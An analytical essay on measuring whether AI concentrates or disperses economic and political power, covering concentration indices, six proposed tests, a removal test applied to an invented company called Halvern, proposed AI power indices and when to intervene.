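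The Herfindahl-Hirschman index doesn't change when a newcomer replaces an incumbent of the same size, so it can't show who gained, or why. In *Trends in Competition in the United States*, Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024) imagine a market in which the four largest firms' share rises from 50 to 90 per cent in a decade. Competition has declined if the firms bought their competitors and then raised prices, but it has worked as it should if they grew by offering better products at lower prices. Shapiro and Yurukoglu cite research showing that American industries that became more concentrated also tended to have larger increases in output and productivity.

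As Akimitsu notes, the economists Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton also warned in 2019 against inferring market power directly from concentration, and wanted each industry studied separately.

The index also depends on the area one treats as the market. Shapiro and Yurukoglu use hardware stores as an example. Suppose ten equally large cities each have one local store with no competitor. The national index is only 1,000, although every customer faces a monopoly. Two national chains then replace the local stores and split sales equally in every city. The national index rises to 5,000, while the index within each city falls from 10,000 to 5,000. Customers now have more choice, but someone looking only at the national index might conclude that they have less.

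Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, found that this problem affects real statistics. Official American data put soda cans in the same industry as paint cans, and plastic soda bottles in a different one. The economists instead used a yearly survey in which about 25,000 consumers reported the brands they bought. The median concentration index across 336 narrow markets fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019. When the economists combined the markets into broad sectors, they found that concentration rose over the same period.

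Yurukoglu co-wrote both papers, so their findings aren't independent, and the survey mostly leaves out goods that businesses sell to one another, such as AI chips. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, accuses Shapiro and Yurukoglu of dismissing a growing body of evidence. The criticism has some merit, because competition could weaken across the economy for years before anyone completed enough single-industry studies to prove it.

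Akimitsu's figures for chip-making largely avoid the boundary problem. But even a perfectly measured score of 10,000 for ASML's most advanced machines wouldn't show that AI gave the company its power, because ASML was already their only maker before 2022.

Counting business relationships instead of sales creates another problem, because different companies can be called the most central in AI depending on the measure. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors from more than 13,000 public documents. Google has the most relationships. OpenAI ranks first on a measure that gives more weight to links with well-connected organisations, and Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream of it.

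The same data give computing and hardware a concentration index of only 540 on the usual scale, compared with Akimitsu's 8,100 for advanced chip packaging. Cen and colleagues count relationships, so a small partnership can have the same effect on the index as a contract worth billions. They expect an index based on revenue would be higher.

### Six tests

Shapiro and Yurukoglu leave out political power because studying it requires very different evidence. The tests below combine economic and political evidence, and allow for the possibility that AI disperses power.

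| What to measure | If AI is an add-on | If AI is a new source | If AI disperses power | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover among top firms and fortunes | Incumbents keep most top places | Entrants take many top places and stay | The top's total share falls | Rankings, rich lists, records of firms opening and closing |
| Division of profit among layers of supply | Most goes to established owners of chips, data centres and distribution | Much goes to new model developers | Competition passes most gains to customers | Accounts, prices, share ownership |
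| Whether AI developers survive losing one supplier | They shrink or accept its terms | A few entrants replace it quickly | Many small developers can replace it | Contracts, outages, ended partnerships |
| How long a model lead lasts | Only incumbents can keep a long lead | An entrant keeps a long lead | Anyone can soon run an equally good model | Private tests, including tests of unreleased models |
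| Leaders' dependence on human staff | Leaders still need their staff to cooperate | Leaders can act even if staff refuse | Staff and citizens can refuse more easily | Who has to approve and carry out decisions |
| Who prevails when companies and states conflict | Money, law or force decides, as before | Control of AI decides | Neither can impose its terms on the public | Demands, concessions, available alternatives |

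Turnover, profits, supplier losses and model leads mainly show whether entrants are gaining. The evidence on staff and conflicts is more useful for detecting a new kind of power, because an incumbent could acquire that power without any turnover.

For turnover, it helps to know how a market became more concentrated. Benkard and his co-authors split changes in the concentration index into the effects of firms entering, leaving, merging, selling businesses and gaining share from one another. Entry and exit had the largest effects but nearly cancelled each other out, while mergers consistently raised concentration. Anyone applying this method to AI would have to decide how to treat deals like Microsoft's with Inflection AI. If they counted Inflection as an ordinary failure, they would miss that an incumbent had hired most of its staff.

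Turnover can differ between companies that use AI and companies that make it. In *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024) compared how cloud computing and AI affected Chinese firms. Cloud computing made firms of all sizes more likely to close and lowered concentration. AI had no effect on entry, but it made larger firms less likely to close and raised concentration. AI therefore seems to add to the advantage of large firms that use it, but the study doesn't show whether incumbents or entrants will lead in making models.

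Profits are hard to interpret because a higher margin can have several causes. Suppose a developer charges $12 for work that costs it $10, a ratio of price to cost of 1.2. The ratio rises to 1.6 if the developer raises its price to $16 or if its cost falls to $7.50, but only the price rise hurts customers. Researchers also have to split each company's profits among its owners, since incumbents hold large stakes in entrants such as Anthropic.

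A developer can survive losing a supplier if its money lasts longer than the search for a replacement:

C / B > T

where C is the cash it has, B its monthly losses without the supplier, and T the number of months it needs to find a replacement. With $20 billion in cash and losses of $2 billion a month, it has ten months. That is enough if another cloud company has spare chips, but not if somebody has to build a data centre over eighteen months. A supplier's share of the developer's computing power therefore matters less than how quickly the developer could replace it.

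Public information about these relationships is patchy. About 80 per cent of the relationships in Cen and colleagues' data, counted month by month, appear in only one document. On 3 February 2026, one news outlet described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. Regulators could get better evidence by asking for the contracts and for each developer's plan for moving its work elsewhere.

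Measuring a model lead requires access to unreleased models as well as public ones. It would also help to record what the leader gained during its lead, since four months could be enough time to win a large customer but not to design better chips.

The useful measure of dependence on staff is the number of people who could stop an order by refusing, including any engineers who could switch off the AI. The total number of employees is a poor measure. A ministry could replace 9,000 of its 10,000 staff and still need the same three officials to authorise an arrest. Another could keep all its staff but let its minister bypass them by giving orders directly to AI systems.

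It also matters whether the AI would refuse a request. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much language models help people who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on who asks, in which language and whom the request affects. A model that helped a president but refused the president's opponents would strengthen the president even if both sides had access to it. But tests of public models can't show how a ruler's privately retrained version would behave.

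To apply Dahl's measure to conflicts between companies and states, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the pressure. They also need to look for conflicts that never became public. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that keeping an issue off the agenda is a form of power. If ministers drop a proposed AI law because they expect the industry to defeat it, no lobbying battle will appear in the records.

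### The removal test

A thought experiment can help distinguish between the power a company gets from AI and the power it gets from older assets. It compares the power the company would have without its AI to the power it would have with the AI but without the older assets.

The removal test resembles a method from game theory, because it treats AI and older assets as the two members of a coalition. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) distinguishes measures of concentration from measures of a player's position in a network and measures based on what coalitions can achieve.

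Halvern, an invented company, has sold office software since the 1990s and now has a leading AI model. Its older assets are its customers, brand, cash and data centres. The table gives its yearly profit and its chances of success in two conflicts.

| What Halvern has | Yearly profit | Chance that a ministry drops a rule it opposes | Chance of keeping its services running if all staff walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
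| Older assets and AI | $14 billion | 50% | 80% |
| Older assets only | $5 billion | 45% | 5% |
| AI only | $2 billion | 15% | 60% |
| Neither | $0 | 10% | – |

Halvern would lose $9 billion of profit without its AI and $12 billion without its older assets. Those losses add up to more than its whole profit because $7 billion of it comes from having both, for example by selling the AI to existing customers. A standard way to divide such a joint gain, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is to average what each asset adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The AI's share is

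½ × [V(AI) + V(both) − V(older)]

where V is the yearly profit with the assets in brackets. This gives $5.5 billion for the AI and leaves $8.5 billion for the older assets. Halvern's wealth is mostly an add-on, though the AI contributes a lot.

Its influence over the ministry is an even clearer add-on. AI raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, while the older assets, such as money for lobbying, raise it by 35. In the walkout, by contrast, Halvern can hardly operate without AI, but it probably can with AI, even without the older assets. AI has therefore given this incumbent a power over its employees that its money and data centres did not.

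AI can therefore strengthen one kind of power a company already has and give it another kind that is new. Combining Halvern's three results into one score would hide the most important change.

The answers depend on whether one removes AI from a single company or from all of them. Halvern now earns $14 billion. If it alone lost AI, its profit would fall by $9 billion, to $5 billion, because its rivals would keep theirs. If nobody had AI, Halvern might earn $8 billion, as it did before. On that estimate, AI has increased its profit by $6 billion, and the other $3 billion of the drop is what Halvern would lose by falling behind its rivals. The world without AI is the better comparison for measuring who has gained, while removing AI from one company shows how much that company now depends on it.

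Halvern may also have bought some of its data centres with profits from AI. Counting those as older assets would understate AI's contribution, so "older" covers only what Halvern owned in November 2022. For real companies, most of these numbers would be guesses, but outages, strikes, cancelled contracts and lost suppliers can show what happens when one part is actually missing.

### An index of AI power

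*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular measure of how AI changes the balance of power. It compares this measure to the Human Development Index, which drew attention to health and education as well as national income. The paper presents a design for the index but does not calculate it.

The index builds on Dahl's definition of power. For each relationship in which A has power over B, it would record the bases, means and scope of A's power, and how much A changes the chance that B takes each action. It would add two more dimensions, what A gives up to exert the influence and what B gives up by complying, for a total of six.

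A technology company's computing capacity, for example, is a base of power over a university. Offering researchers access to it is a means, and the scope might be their choice of research topics. If the offer raises a laboratory's chance of studying a topic from 20 to 50 per cent, the degree of power is 30 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues begin with four groups: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships. Each relationship has six dimensions, so there are 72 entries. The researchers would publish the individual entries as well as overall profiles, because the dimensions may not be comparable. A falling score wouldn't always be an improvement. The researchers don't want to eliminate every disparity, since governments should arguably have more power than companies to make laws.

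One recommended way to choose the indicators is the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because some participants have power over others. For example, a campaigner might hesitate to contradict an engineer from a large AI company in an open meeting.

The share of the S&P 500 made up by its ten largest companies is a poor indicator of how AI affects wealth and power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, includes a comment that calls this figure "fairly conclusive" but adds that it could be a bubble. Even a lasting rise would show only that a few companies had grown more valuable, not how much of the growth came from AI or what power it gave them.

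The proposed index would also miss much of the difference between an add-on and a new source. If it treated the technology sector as one group, it would hide any shift from Google to OpenAI, although Kim and colleagues say the final version could divide the sector further. It would also hide a president's growing independence from officials if it counted them all as one government. The index could be more useful here if it separated incumbents from entrants and leaders from their staff. Its designers would still need something like the removal test to find out how much of a change came from AI.

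*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents a narrower index, with pilot results, that assesses AI producers on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability to measure how far the people affected by AI can shape it. This is closer to a test of dispersal. But a company could consult the public often, publish everything it heard and then ignore it, so the index would need to record whether anyone had forced the company to make a change.

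### When to measure

A young industry can look open just before it becomes concentrated. Someone counting firms during the early rush into American carmaking, which Beraja and Buera describe, could have mistaken that rush for a lasting dispersal of power. Estimates of the peak number of firms also differ, from about 275 in one source to 55 in another that misses many small firms.

Averages can also make it hard to see when turnover stops. Suppose two of the ten largest AI firms lose their places every year for ten years, and then none do. At the end of year 12, the five-year average is still 1.2 firms a year, although no firm has lost its place for two years. An average over a shorter period would show the change sooner but vary more by chance, so it makes sense to publish both.

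Economists disagree about how much harm it does to wait before intervening. Beraja and Buera's case for waiting changes if the first company to become large can block all the others. If competition law can't prevent this, the government must be ready to subsidise small rivals as soon as that company appears. The OECD warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may let concentration become hard to reverse.

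Waiting for clear evidence is riskier with political power than with economic power. An economist can study a monopoly after it forms, and a court can still break it up. But people who gain political power can change the courts, election rules and official statistics that others would use to detect or reverse the gain. PowerBench cites work by MacAskill and Assadi (2026) on how a distribution of power can become entrenched in this way. By the time the outcomes of conflicts between companies and states clearly showed a new kind of power, it might be too late to act.

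Before any conflict occurs, governments could track how hard it would be to end their dependence on AI. They could regularly test how long an agency would need to replace its AI supplier, and whether its staff could still do the essential work without AI. If the replacement time rose from six months to three years, a government elected for four years would need most of its term to change supplier, and would have lost much of its bargaining power even if the supplier had never made a threat.
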